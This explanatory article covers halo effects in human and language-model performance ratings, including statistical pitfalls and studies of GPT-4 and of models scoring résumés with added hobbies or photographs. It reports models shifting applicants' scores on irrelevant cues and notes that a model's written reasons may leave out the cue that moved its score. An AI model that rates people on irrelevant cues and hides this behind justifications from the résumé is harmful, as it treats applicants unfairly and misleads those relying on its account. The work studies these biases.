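# Halo effects in performance ratings by language models and by people, and whether instructions reduce them

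## What a halo effect is and how an experiment detects one

A halo effect occurs when a general impression of a person, or one known fact about them, influences judgments of their other qualities despite being no evidence about those qualities. For example, a teacher marks a pupil's algebra slightly higher because she likes the pupil's manners, or a manager judges an employee's latest report to be less thorough because he remembers that the employee once missed a deadline. Psychologists have studied the effect in people for more than a century. Researchers now also look for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because employers and schools have begun to use these models to assign scores.

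Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named the effect in "A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings" (1920). He collected army officers' ratings of the men under them on physique, intelligence, leadership and character, and found that men rated high on one quality tended to be rated high on the others. In one rater's scores for 137 aviation cadets, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .51 with physique and .64 with character, according to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook on selecting staff. (A correlation of 0 means that two sets of scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise together in a straight line.) Thorndike called such correlations "too high and too even". A man's build is unlikely to reveal so much about his mind, and a rater who judged each quality separately should have produced some strong correlations and some weak ones. Thorndike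 concluded that the officers thought of a man as good or inferior in general and let that opinion influence every score.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, set out to produce a halo effect in an experiment rather than infer it from a pattern in scores. They filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with the same college instructor, a French-speaking Belgian with a marked accent in English. In one he was warm, respectful of students and keen on discussion. In the other he was cold, and explained that he gave weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one version, said how much they would like him as a teacher, and then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from extremely appealing to extremely irritating.

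Mean liking was 5.48 in the warm group and 3.18 in the cold group, on an eight-point scale. Most students who saw the warm version found the man's appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating (t = 4.71). Here t is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error, and chance alone seldom produces a value above 2. The gaps for mannerisms (t = 4.06) and accent (t = 3.78) were in the same direction and nearly as clear. To check whether he had acted differently in the warm version, perhaps by smiling more, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his looks and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions (t below 1).

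The students did not notice this effect. The experimenters asked 34 of them whether their liking for the instructor had affected the other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 the reverse, whether the qualities they had rated had affected their liking. Those who had seen the cold instructor said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less, when the influence had run the other way. Most kept to their denials when pressed. One said of his appearance, "I made my judgment about his appearance and then I stuck with it". This matters for whether instructions can help, because raters who are told to disregard an impression have to correct for an influence they may be unable to detect.

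Nisbett and Wilson also distinguished a weak version of the effect from a strong one. In the weak version, which is not very surprising, people who see only a photograph of a stranger guess at the stranger's character by assuming that nice-looking people are nice. In the strong version, the impression alters judgments of things the rater can see clearly. Ratings of written work should belong to the strong version, because the rater can read the whole work.

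An earlier experiment by David Landy and Harold Sigall, from 1974, shows this with essays. Sixty male students rated a good or a poor essay on a nine-point scale, with a photograph of an attractive woman as its supposed author, a photograph of an unattractive woman, or no photograph. The good essay received 6.7 with the attractive photograph, 6.6 with none and 5.9 with the unattractive one. For the poor essay the figures were 5.2, 4.7 and 2.7. So the attractive photograph added 0.1 points to the good essay and 0.5 to the poor one, while the unattractive photograph took away 0.7 and 2.0. Most of the gap between the two photographs was a penalty. A halo effect that lowers ratings because the impression is unfavourable is a negative halo, or horn effect. (Psychometricians have also used "negative halo error" for something else, a correlation among ratings that is lower than the true one.)

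An LLM rater is a large language model that receives a piece of work, a rating scale and some instructions, and returns a score. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, write that organisations are increasingly adopting such models for evaluative tasks. *From Text to Insight* (2024) reported that GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, rated knowledge work more consistently than people did but was still prone to the halo effect. By definition, a rater can show a halo effect without liking anyone. To detect one, an experimenter needs only scores of the same work with and without a fact that should not affect the score.

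### Two measurements under one name

Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, reviewed the definitions of halo in use and found that researchers had not agreed on one. Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two measurements. In the first, an experimenter adds a piece of information to the work, called a halo cue, and measures how much the rating changes, which is the halo shift. In the second, a researcher adds nothing, has a rater score the work on several criteria, and checks whether the scores correlate too strongly. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, describes this kind of halo as correlation among a rater's sub-scores beyond what true ability structure explains. This report calls it between-criteria halo.

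People who write clearly may well reason clearly too, and if they do, a rater who scores them high on both has made no mistake. Researchers distinguish true halo, the correlation that really exists among the qualities, from illusory halo, the correlation that raters add. A table of ratings shows only the two combined. William Cooper's review "Ubiquitous Halo" (1981) is a standard reference on this problem. Solomonson and Lance (1997) define halo error as the effect of raters' general impressions on their ratings of specific qualities.

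Ratings can correlate even when there is no true halo and neither judgment influences the other. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a football player and a drama student who rate other men for likability and good looks. The football player likes hearty men and admires brawn, and the drama student likes wit and a lean, ascetic face. If hearty men tend to be brawny and witty men tend to be lean, each rater's scores for likability and looks will correlate positively, even though the two raters give their top marks to different men.

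Researchers have tried to measure the true correlation separately and subtract it, using films of performances whose true levels they knew. Murphy and Reynolds (1988), in *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, varied the true correlation widely across sets of videotapes and found that it had only a small effect on the correlation in the ratings. The ratings differed reliably only when the differences between the films were extreme. Several other studies found that ratings correlated less than the true qualities did, as if halo were negative. *An Examination of Negative Halo Error in Ratings* argues, with support from reanalyses of earlier data, that raters can show ordinary positive halo and still produce a correlation below the true one, because they also judge inaccurately.

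A little arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Suppose that each score is the true level of a quality, plus a general impression that enters every score alike, plus random error, all independent of one another. Let the true levels have variance 1 and correlate at *r*, and let the impression have variance *h* and the error variance *e*. Two scores then correlate at

(*r* + *h*) / (1 + *h* + *e*).

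With *r* = .5, *h* = .5 and *e* = 1, the scores correlate at .40, which is less than the qualities do, even though the rater has a substantial halo. Subtracting the true correlation from the observed one would give −.10, which has the wrong sign.

Because of difficulties like these, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993), in *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, proposed a moratorium on halo indices as outcome measures in applied research. They reviewed the traditional view that halo error is common, inflates correlations, comes from a general evaluation and does harm, and judged every major element of it wrong or problematic. A moratorium may go too far when several raters score the same essays. The true correlation between the rated qualities is then the same for every rater, so a difference between raters' correlations is evidence about the raters, though random error can also affect it. But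 a high correlation alone doesn't prove error, in a person or in a model. An experiment that adds a cue avoids this problem because the work and its true correlations stay the same in both conditions.

### When a cue is fair evidence

Adding a cue brings a difficulty of its own. Some cues are evidence. Suppose a manager wants to know how able an employee is and has one new report to go by, along with a record of past reports. One report is a noisy sample of ability, so a sensible estimate combines the two:

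estimated ability = *w* × (quality of the new report) + (1 − *w*) × (average of past reports),

where the weight *w* grows with the reliability of a single report as a guide. If *w* is 0.7, a past average of 8 in place of 6 should raise the estimate by 0.6 points. The manager who lets this happen is reasoning well. If the question is how good the new report is, the same 0.6 points are an error, since not a word of the report has changed.

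Bias is harder to distinguish from reasonable inference when the work is ambiguous. If a report states the result of a calculation without showing it, the author's record bears on whether the result is right. This is close to the weak version of the halo effect, where an impression fills a gap in what the rater knows. To call a shift in ratings an error, an experimenter therefore has to ask raters to judge the piece of work as it stands, and should choose work that contains everything the rating requires. The choice of cue also matters. A face or a hobby is hardly evidence of a report's quality, whereas last year's performance rating can reasonably count as evidence. A half-point shift after raters see that rating is therefore weaker proof of bias than the same shift after they see a photograph.

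Past performance can also push ratings in the opposite direction to a halo, which is called contrast. In *Effects of previous performance on evaluations of present performance* (1985), Murphy and colleagues showed 82 people three filmed lectures by one lecturer. Everyone saw the same average lecture last, after either two good lectures or two poor ones, and people rated it higher after the poor ones. In a companion experiment with 183 people, *Effects of Subsequent Performance on Evaluations of Previous Performance* (1986), the average lecture came first. When people rated it from memory after a delay, their ratings shifted towards the quality of the later lectures. Psychologists call a shift towards the context "assimilation", and a halo shift is one example. So if a cue doesn't change the average rating, it may have had no effect, or it may have moved some ratings towards it and others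 away from it.

These experiments compared a good context with a poor one. Kravitz and Balzer (1992), in *Context effects in performance appraisal*, objected that the results of such a design cannot be interpreted unambiguously. Without a group that sees no context, a gap between the good and poor conditions could come from a bonus, a penalty or both. Their own experiment, with 123 undergraduates, included a group that saw no other lectures before the average one. Landy and Sigall could detect a penalty because they had a similar comparison group, which saw no photograph.

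### The halo shift and its units

For a set of *n* works that a rater scores both with and without the cue, the halo shift is

*H* = (mean rating with the cue) − (mean rating of the same works without it).

If there is a halo effect, the rating after a cue minus the control rating is positive when the cue is favourable and negative when it is unfavourable. A harsh rater is harsh in both conditions, so the subtraction also cancels out severity, which is how harshly a rater scores in general, unless ratings reach the top or bottom of the scale.

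A shift of half a point means one thing on a five-point scale and another on a hundred-point scale. To compare studies, researchers divide by a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread:

*d* = *H* / *s*,

where *s* is most naturally the standard deviation of the ratings without the cue. The choice of *s* deserves a look in any comparison between people and models. If human ratings of a set of reports have a standard deviation of 1.25 and a model's ratings have one of 0.5, a shift of half a point gives *d* = 0.4 for the people and *d* = 1.0 for the model. Both moved the scores by the same amount. For an employee whose pay depends on a fixed threshold, the half point is what counts; for one whom the employer ranks against colleagues scored by the same rater, the standardised figure says more. A study that reports both leaves the reader free to choose.

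The comparison between the model and people is the difference between their shifts, *H*(model) − *H*(people), measured with the same works, cue and scale. This difference needs its own margin of error. If a study finds a statistically significant shift in the model but not in people, that does not establish that the model is more biased, because the difference between the shifts may be well within that margin.

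Some benchmarks measure the effect in units other than scale points. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models for 30 biases, including the halo effect, with pairs of management scenarios. The control and treatment texts in each pair were almost identical apart from the part meant to elicit the bias, and the model answered them in separate calls. The score, in its most common form, is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger of them, with a sign that accounts for the order of the options. For the halo effect the models averaged 0.34, ranging from 0.14 for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, to 0.53 for WizardLM-2 8x22B, while a program that chose at random scored −0.02. The result establishes that the effect was widespread among these models, which date from 2024 or earlier. Its size is harder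 to judge because the score for a one-point move depends on where the move falls on the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a move from 1 to 2 scores 0.50 and a move from 6 to 7 scores 0.14, so an average of 0.34 cannot be converted back into points.

### Why repeated runs are not extra raters

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request can produce a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. If one model is run a hundred times, the spread in its ratings reflects only this randomness, because every run uses the same weights, the numbers that training fixed in the model. The results can't be treated like ratings from a hundred people, who have different histories and standards.

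Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much information repetition adds. They collected 52,500 verdicts from seven openly available models, ten per item, on whether an answer to a reasoning problem agreed with a reference answer. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by one model on the same item, *N* verdicts are worth

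*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, ρ lay between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten verdicts carried the information of 1.07 to 1.81. More runs barely help. At ρ = 0.5 a thousand runs are worth just under two independent verdicts, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. Those were yes-or-no verdicts by models of modest size, and the exact figures need not hold for ten-point ratings by larger ones. The reason for the correlation is general, though: what the model makes of an item stays much the same from run to run.

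For a halo experiment the remedy is simple. The analyst averages the runs for each work in each condition, subtracts to get one difference per work, and computes the standard error from those differences:

standard error of *H* = (standard deviation of the *n* differences) / √*n*.

Forty reports yield forty differences, whether the model rated each report once or fifty times. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, states the same rule and uses the statistical term for breaking it, pseudoreplication. Repeated runs show how this model rates these particular works on average, but they cannot show that the shift would appear with other works. They also do not reduce the shift, because it is a systematic error. Sunkavalli writes that averaging repeated calls makes an essay score stable but no more accurate.

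A claim about language models in general needs many models, just as a claim about people needs many people. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Malberg and colleagues also found that some models from one family show similar biases, so a panel of twenty may hold fewer than twenty independent cases. Comparing a hundred people with a hundred runs of one model is uneven because the runs sample only one model. The model's margin of error will look very small, and the standardised shift will look very large if the analyst divides the shift by the spread among runs.

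### Four cells for testing an instruction

A mitigation instruction warns a rater of a bias or tells the rater to ignore certain information. Testing one takes four conditions, or cells: with and without the cue, each with and without the instruction. In an example with invented numbers, a model rates forty reports from 1 to 10. The cue is a sentence stating that the author received poor ratings last year, and the instruction reads, "Judge only the report, and disregard anything you know about its author." The table gives two possible outcomes for the cells with the instruction.

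| Invented mean ratings | No cue | Unfavourable cue | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Instruction, outcome A | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| Instruction, outcome B | 6.9 | 5.9 | −1.0 |

Without the instruction the halo shift is 5.0 − 6.0 = −1.0. The remaining shift is the same subtraction with the instruction present in both cells:

*R* = (mean with instruction and cue) − (mean with instruction and no cue).

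In outcome A the difference is 5.9 − 6.0 = −0.1, so the instruction has removed nine tenths of the bias. In outcome B it is 5.9 − 6.9 = −1.0, so the instruction has raised the ratings for everyone without reducing the bias. An employer who adopted it would still mark down authors with a poor record by a full point.

To save effort, an experimenter might leave out the cell with the instruction and no cue. The remaining ratings, 6.0, 5.0 and 5.9, are the same in both outcomes, so they cannot show how much the instruction reduced the halo effect and how much it changed scores in general. The difference between 6.0 and 5.9 combines the cue's remaining effect with the instruction's general effect. An instruction that only makes the rater more lenient can therefore seem to bring the biased rating almost back to its unbiased level. If the cue is favourable, an instruction that only makes the rater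 harsher can seem to remove the halo effect. A warning about bias could plausibly make a rater more cautious or more lenient in general.

The instruction's wording has to make sense in all four cells. "Ignore last year's rating" is an odd thing to tell a rater who has seen no rating, and it may suggest that there was a bad one. A general phrase such as the one above avoids this. Crowding at the end of the scale can also hide bias. If the instruction lifts ordinary ratings to 9.5 out of 10, a favourable cue can raise them by at most half a point, so the shift shrinks even though the rater may be as biased as before.

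A remaining shift can also change sign. If the no-cue mean with the instruction had been 5.5 in the example, the remaining shift would be +0.4, and authors with a poor record would have a small advantage. An average can hide such overcorrection, because the remaining shift can be near zero whether the instruction removes the bias from every rating or overcorrects half of them and leaves the other half biased. The spread of the per-work differences helps to distinguish these cases.

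The four-cell design needs many works to show that an instruction reduces a halo effect. The change due to the instruction, *R* − *H*, combines four means where a shift combines two, so with equal scatter and independent errors its standard error is √2 times as large. If the instruction halves the bias, the change is also only half the size of the original shift. Detecting the change with the same confidence then takes eight times as many works per cell as detecting the bias. An experiment just large enough to find a halo effect will therefore usually be too small to show that an instruction halved it.

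## GPT-4, newer models and human raters judging the same work

In *From Text to Insight*, Ning Li, Huaikang Zhou and Mingze Xu compared language models with people as raters of written knowledge work and tested the models for a halo effect. The August 2024 preprint covered only GPT-4. The version in the summer 2026 issue of *Personnel Psychology* covers 744 pieces of work and adds OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and DeepSeek v3. The researchers report in the published abstract that the newer models were barely susceptible to the halo effect and that GPT-4 was more vulnerable. The size of the effect remains uncertain because neither abstract includes the wording of the halo cue, the prompts, the rating scales or the number of people who rated each piece.

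### Accuracy against expert judgment

The two versions measure accuracy against different standards. In the preprint, the researchers combined several GPT-4 ratings of each piece and found that the result correlated strongly with the combined ratings of people. This correlation cannot show that the model is the better rater, because a model that is right will disagree with people wherever they are wrong. It can also hide a shared bias, because a flattering fact about an author that raises both the model's scores and the people's will make the two agree more closely.

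In the published version, the researchers compared model and human ratings with the consensus of an outside expert panel. The best model agreed with the experts slightly more than the pooled human ratings did, with a correlation of 0.62 against 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, a rater with a correlation of 0.62 would agree with the experts about which of two randomly chosen pieces is better 71% of the time, compared with 67% for a correlation of 0.50 and 50% for guessing.

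That lead is the gap between the highest of several model results and the result for a single human pool, so it somewhat overstates the models' advantage. Whether it could be due to chance depends on how many pieces the experts rated, which the abstract doesn't include. If the two correlations came from separate samples, a gap of this size would need about 250 pieces in each to reach conventional statistical significance. Fewer would be enough if the model and the people tended to agree about the same pieces, which is likely. Errors by the experts would lower both correlations in the same proportion, so they would not explain the gap.

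An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers helps to estimate roughly whether a larger pool of people would have caught up. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams*, Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong (2024) had 122 teams, and later 139 individuals, both write a series of articles on job hunting for college students and plan a digital transformation for a traditional retail chain. Some of the teams had access to ChatGPT, and all of the individuals used it. Six online judges scored each of the 522 results from 1 to 10 for overall quality, novelty and usefulness, without knowing the conditions under which it was produced.

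For the teams' work, the six judges' average score for overall quality had a reliability of 0.76. This figure, Cronbach's alpha, estimates how much of the variation in the averages reflects what the judges agree on, as opposed to individual taste and error. A standard formula converts the reliability α of an average over *k* judges into the reliability of one judge:

α / (*k* − (*k* − 1)α) = 0.759 / (6 − 5 × 0.759) ≈ 0.34.

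So about two thirds of the variation in one judge's scores was taste or error that the other judges did not share.

If the human pool in *From Text to Insight* was equally reliable, its pooled correlation of 0.50 with the experts would correspond to about 0.34 for one person and 0.57 for an unlimited number of similar people (0.50 divided by the square root of 0.759). The best model's correlation with the experts would then be much higher than a single rater's and slightly higher than that of a crowd of any size. Adding more raters would not remove a halo effect that most of them share.

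Accuracy figures like these reveal little about halo effects. If a cue lowers every rating by two points, the correlation with the experts doesn't change at all, because the order of the pieces and the distances between them stay the same. The correlation falls only when the cue affects some pieces more than others. Suppose that a random half of the pieces carry a cue that shifts their ratings by *H*, and that ratings without the cue have standard deviation *s*. A correlation of *r* then becomes

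*r* / √(1 + *H*² / 4*s*²).

A shift of half a standard deviation lowers 0.62 only to 0.60, and a shift of a full standard deviation lowers it to 0.55, still above the human pool's 0.50. An employer could choose the most accurate model available and still get one that heavily penalises some employees for something irrelevant.

### What the 35.6% could mean

In the preprint, the researchers concluded that language models are prone to biases such as the halo effect, "mirroring human evaluative biases". The study's only figure for the effect, "GPT-4 declining 35.6%", appears in parentheses in the published abstract, after the remark that earlier models are more vulnerable. The abstract does not specify what declined or under which cue.

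The most natural reading is that GPT-4's average rating fell by 35.6% when it saw something unfavourable, which would be a very large halo shift. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, work by teams without ChatGPT averaged 5.59 for overall quality, with a standard deviation of 1.14. A 35.6% fall would lower that average to 3.60, a loss of 2.0 points or about 1.7 standard deviations. Access to ChatGPT raised a team's score by 0.42 points, so the unfavourable information would have nearly five times as large an effect. Human raters can also impose penalties of this size. In Landy and Sigall's experiment, an unattractive photograph lowered the rating of the good essay by 11% and that of the poor essay by 43%.

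The figure could also refer to a drop in GPT-4's agreement with the experts, for example from 0.50 to 0.32. By the formula above, a cue on a random half of the pieces would have to shift their ratings by 2.4 standard deviations to cause that drop. A smaller average shift could cause it if the cue affected some pieces much more than others.

A third possibility is that 35.6% of the pieces received a lower rating than before. If each of those lost one point and the rest stayed the same, the average shift would be −0.36 points. The plausible readings imply shifts ranging from about a third of a point to two points or more, so the 35.6% cannot be compared with halo shifts from other experiments.

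The word "declining" suggests an unfavourable cue. The abstracts give no matching figure for a favourable one, so it is unclear whether bad information moved GPT-4's ratings more than good information did. Without the wording of the cue and the prompt, it is also hard to judge how much of any shift was error and how much was reasonable inference.

Neither abstract reports a halo shift for the human raters, so "mirroring" could mean that they saw the same cue and reacted as GPT-4 did, or only that GPT-4 showed a bias psychologists had already found in people. The study is evidence that the best model agreed with experts more closely than a pool of people did, but its abstracts do not establish whether any model was less prone to halo effects than those people.

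### Whether newer models resist the effect

The researchers describe the newer models' susceptibility as "minimal" but don't give a number. Three of the five models come from OpenAI, so the contrast between GPT-4 and its successors is not just a difference between companies. It's less clear why they differ. GPT-5 and o3 can reason at length before they answer, which GPT-4 was not trained to do, but they also had newer training data and more extensive training in following instructions. DeepSeek v3 normally answers without a long reasoning stage, so if it was among the resistant models, such reasoning cannot be necessary for resistance.

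GPT-4 is also the only clearly older model of the five, so it is weak evidence for a claim about a whole generation. In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the smallest of the 20 models had the lowest halo score. A weak model may be less affected by a cue because it makes little use of the information it is given, so a small shift doesn't by itself show good judgment. This explanation is less likely for the newer models in *From Text to Insight*, which also tended to be better evaluators.

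### Changing the model instead of the instructions

Neither abstract mentions an instruction to reduce the bias, so there is no remaining shift to report and the four-cell test cannot be applied. The researchers offer employers guidance on choosing a model according to how much resistance to bias a task requires.

A new model needs the same kind of check as new instructions. Each model has to rate the same work with and without the cue, because a new model may just be more lenient. A good result for GPT-5 may not hold for its successor, so an employer would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes.

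## Hobbies and photographs added to job applications

The same irrelevant detail can raise one model's scores and lower another's. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Blinded by Context*, where they gave 19 models job applications with and without details about the applicant's life outside work. The applications were for jobs as an app designer, a backend developer and a regulatory specialist at a fictional transport-technology startup. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a low-quality and a medium-quality résumé for each job. The researchers left out outstanding candidates because very strong qualifications might have settled the decision in advance. Each model rated the applicant from 1 to 5 on ten questions about education, skills, experience and personal fit, for a total of 10 to 50, and explained its scores in writing.

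The researchers then added one of three things to the same six résumés:

- **A hobby description.** GPT-4o wrote 200 of these, ten for each of 20 hobbies, in eight to ten sentences each.
- **A photograph in the style of social media.** The 3,000 generated images showed good-looking men and women, white, Black and Asian, in 25 settings. These included formal portraits, scenes of work, everyday places and hobbies.
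- **A video clip.** In 120 silent five-second clips, a white man sat in a remote interview with a café, a house or an office behind him.

Kim and colleagues measured halo shifts only in ratings by models, not by people. They did not test any instruction to ignore the additions, so the study does not show how much of the shift would remain with one.

### How far the scores moved

The table shows the published shifts in total score, averaged over all hobbies, settings or backgrounds. The number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

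| Model | Hobby text | Photograph | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.20 | +0.74 | +0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.06 | +1.46 | +2.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.91 | | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.65 | | |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.12 | | |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −0.51 | | |
| Falcon3 3B | +0.58 | | |
| Falcon3 10B | −0.12 | | |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | | +0.71 | |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | | +1.51 | |
| InternVL2.5 8B | | +0.43 | |
| InternVL2.5 26B | | −0.69 | |
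| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | | +1.84 | |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | | +4.31 | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | | | +1.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | | | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | | | −0.65 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | | | +0.37 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | | | +0.10 |

Hobby texts changed the scores of seven of the eight models by less than 0.7 points on average, on a scale with a range of 40. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was the exception. Photographs usually had more effect. LLaVA-OneVision 72B gave higher total scores with every kind of image, by 3.5 points for snowboarding and 5.7 for a formal portrait on a rooftop. The larger LLaVA's scores changed more than twice as much as the smaller one's.

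Kim and colleagues conclude that images induce stronger halo effects than text, but all of their texts were about hobbies, while two fifths of their images were formal portraits or showed people at work. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini received both texts and images. With GPT-4o, pictures and descriptions of hobbies each raised the total score by 0.20 points, while the portraits and work scenes raised it by 1.4. The effect therefore depended on the subject of the addition and hardly on whether it was a picture. With GPT-4o-mini, pictures did have a larger effect, as those of hobbies raised the total by 0.84 points and the texts raised it by 0.06.

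Some of the photographs may also be fair evidence for some of the questions. A photograph of someone speaking at a podium, for example, is at least slightly relevant to the question about communication and presentation. The two questions on education are a cleaner test, since no photograph can change how well a degree suits a job. On those, GPT-4o's average ratings moved by no more than 0.11 points in either direction, whereas LLaVA-OneVision 72B's rose by 0.27 to 0.77 points per question, which is hard to explain as anything but a halo effect.

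The video shifts also call for caution because the control condition was a résumé with no clip. Each shift therefore combines the effect of the background with the effect of seeing the candidate at all. GPT-4o-mini added 1.95 points with the house behind him and 2.49 with the office, so the choice of background accounts for only about half a point, and the rest of the increase occurred with both clips.

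A photograph also reveals sex and apparent race. LLaVA-OneVision 7B tended to score men above women, by about 0.1 points for Asian applicants and 0.8 for white ones. However, the published shifts for each group do not average to the overall shifts. For InternVL2.5 8B, a studio portrait raises the overall score by 0.28 but lowers the score of all six groups by about 1.5 points or more. The group shifts may have been measured from a different baseline, in which case only the gaps between groups are informative. *PopResume* (2026), a separate test of models that read résumés as images, found that adding a profile photo noticeably increased the direct effect of demographic attributes on scores in 8 of 20 comparisons. A photograph's effect on a score can therefore include ordinary race or sex bias as well as a halo from looking professional.

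### A test that relies on written reasons

Kim and colleagues counted a shift as a halo effect only when they found evidence in the model's explanation that irrelevant material had produced it.

Their irrelevance score measures how far an explanation strays from the résumé. A program called SBERT converts each clause of the explanation, and each component of the résumé, into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each clause, the researchers found the most similar part of the résumé, subtracted that similarity from 1 and squared the result. The score is the average over all *N* clauses:

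*I* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1 − maxⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ))²,

where *e*ᵢ is the list for clause *i*, *r*ⱼ is the list for résumé component *j*, and cos is their similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match. (The published formula also has a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.) A clause with a similarity of 0.8 to some line of the résumé contributes 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.3 contributes 0.49.

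They then used mediation analysis, a method for splitting an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that does not:

*T* = *a* × *b* + *c*.

Here *T* is the total change in the competency score when the addition is present. The addition changes the irrelevance score by *a*, and each unit of irrelevance goes with a change of *b* in the competency score, so *a* × *b* is the indirect effect. The remainder, *c*, is the direct effect. Kim and colleagues recognised a halo effect only if three conditions held:

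1. The total effect *T* is statistically significant.
2. The indirect effect *a* × *b* is significant.
3. The direct effect *c* is not significant.

This pattern is full mediation. If *c* is also significant, the mediation is partial and the case does not count. In the study's results grids, 12 of the 160 model-hobby combinations showed full mediation, as did 64 of 200 for photographs and 12 of 21 for video. The paper's text gives different counts for a few models.

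The third condition, that the direct effect not be significant, is strange because small samples are more likely to meet it. Suppose a photograph adds 2 points, 1.5 indirectly and 0.5 directly. With a standard error of 0.4, the direct effect is not significant and the case counts as a halo effect. Four times as much data would cut the standard error to 0.2, making the same direct effect significant, and the case would no longer count. The condition can also exclude the largest shifts, because a large effect is more likely to include a detectable direct effect.

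InternVL2.5 8B's rise of 0.47 points for an office portrait met the conditions for a halo effect, but GPT-4o-mini's rise of 2.57 points for a studio portrait did not. All 25 kinds of photograph raised GPT-4o-mini's scores, yet Kim and colleagues describe the model as showing no halo effects from images. The grids do not show which condition each omitted result failed, so partial mediation may not explain every omission.

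A more basic difficulty is that the explanation may not show what affected the score. Nisbett and Wilson's students were wrong about what had influenced them, and a model can also leave a cue out of its reasons. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) investigates this problem in hiring decisions and other tasks. A model that gives an applicant two extra points for a photograph, then justifies them entirely from the résumé, would have a low irrelevance score and fail the test. The order of the questionnaire makes this worse, because the explanation comes after the ten ratings. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so if it followed that order, its explanation could not have caused its scores.

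The irrelevance score can also rise for harmless reasons. For example, the remark "This applicant would struggle in a senior role" is relevant but may not resemble any line of the résumé. A model that gives lower scores may write more remarks like this.

The total effect *T*, which is the halo shift, is a better measure because it can be calculated without a theory about the model's reasons. Its weakness is the small number of résumés. Each hobby figure comes from 180 ratings (six résumés, ten descriptions and three runs), but the published analysis does not account for repeated ratings of the same résumé, so the asterisks that mark significance are less trustworthy than the shifts themselves.

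### Why a hobby might lower a score

Llama 3.1 8B gave applications a lower total score when any of the 20 hobbies was added. The score fell by 0.7 points for water sports, 3.1 for singing and 4.7 for baking. The drop for baking amounts to nearly half a point on every question, including those about the applicant's education. Llama 3.1 70B, given the same descriptions, raised its total score for all 20 hobbies.

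To make the descriptions impressive, Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to present each applicant as "highly capable, disciplined, and goal-oriented", and suggested phrases such as "My results far exceeded initial expectations". They removed texts that pointed to job skills, first with an automated check and then by reading the texts themselves. An ordinary halo effect from such descriptions would raise the scores, but the scores fell. Kim and colleagues call this a reverse halo effect, in which favourable information leads to worse ratings.

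The lower marks are a negative halo in the usual sense only if the text gave the model an unfavourable impression of the applicant. It might have, because eight sentences of self-praise about baking look odd beside a résumé with one internship, and a human recruiter might think less of someone who sent them. That impression would explain lower marks for communication, and perhaps for judgment. The marks for education also fell, although the text has no bearing on education. If the unfavourable impression caused that drop too, it is a negative halo.

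Alternatively, the model may have taken the hobby as a sign of the applicant's sex. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 anonymised résumés, with "baking pastries" as a marker for women and "building custom PCs" as a marker for men. The models they tested could infer sex from these details with high accuracy. Across 18 models, the results favoured markers of Chinese and white men, though the differences between the sexes were smaller than those between ethnic groups. A penalty for presumed women would fit the lower scores for baking and singing, but it fits less well with the 2.8-point drop for snowboarding.

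The fall could also have nothing to do with the applicant. A small model may give less weight to a résumé when a long passage on another subject follows it, or may treat off-topic material as a defect in the application. It might also show a contrast effect, comparing the applicant's cooking achievements with a thin work history and rating the history lower. Length and irrelevance could explain a fall common to all the hobbies, of perhaps 0.7 points. They can't be the whole explanation, because the 20 sets of descriptions had the same length and tone but their effects differed by 4 points.

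Baking and seven other hobbies passed the mediation test, but this shows only that the model's explanations strayed further from the résumé when its scores fell, which any of these accounts would predict. Two further conditions would better distinguish the accounts. The first would use an equally long passage that does not describe the applicant, such as a history of the office building. If scores fall by the same amount, the cause is distraction. The second would ask the model how favourable an impression the hobby text makes on its own. If the model judges the baker's character favourably but still gives a low score, the drop is not a negative halo effect.

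### Attractive faces

Kim and colleagues used uniformly good-looking faces so that only the setting would vary. Other researchers varied the face, but without a résumé.

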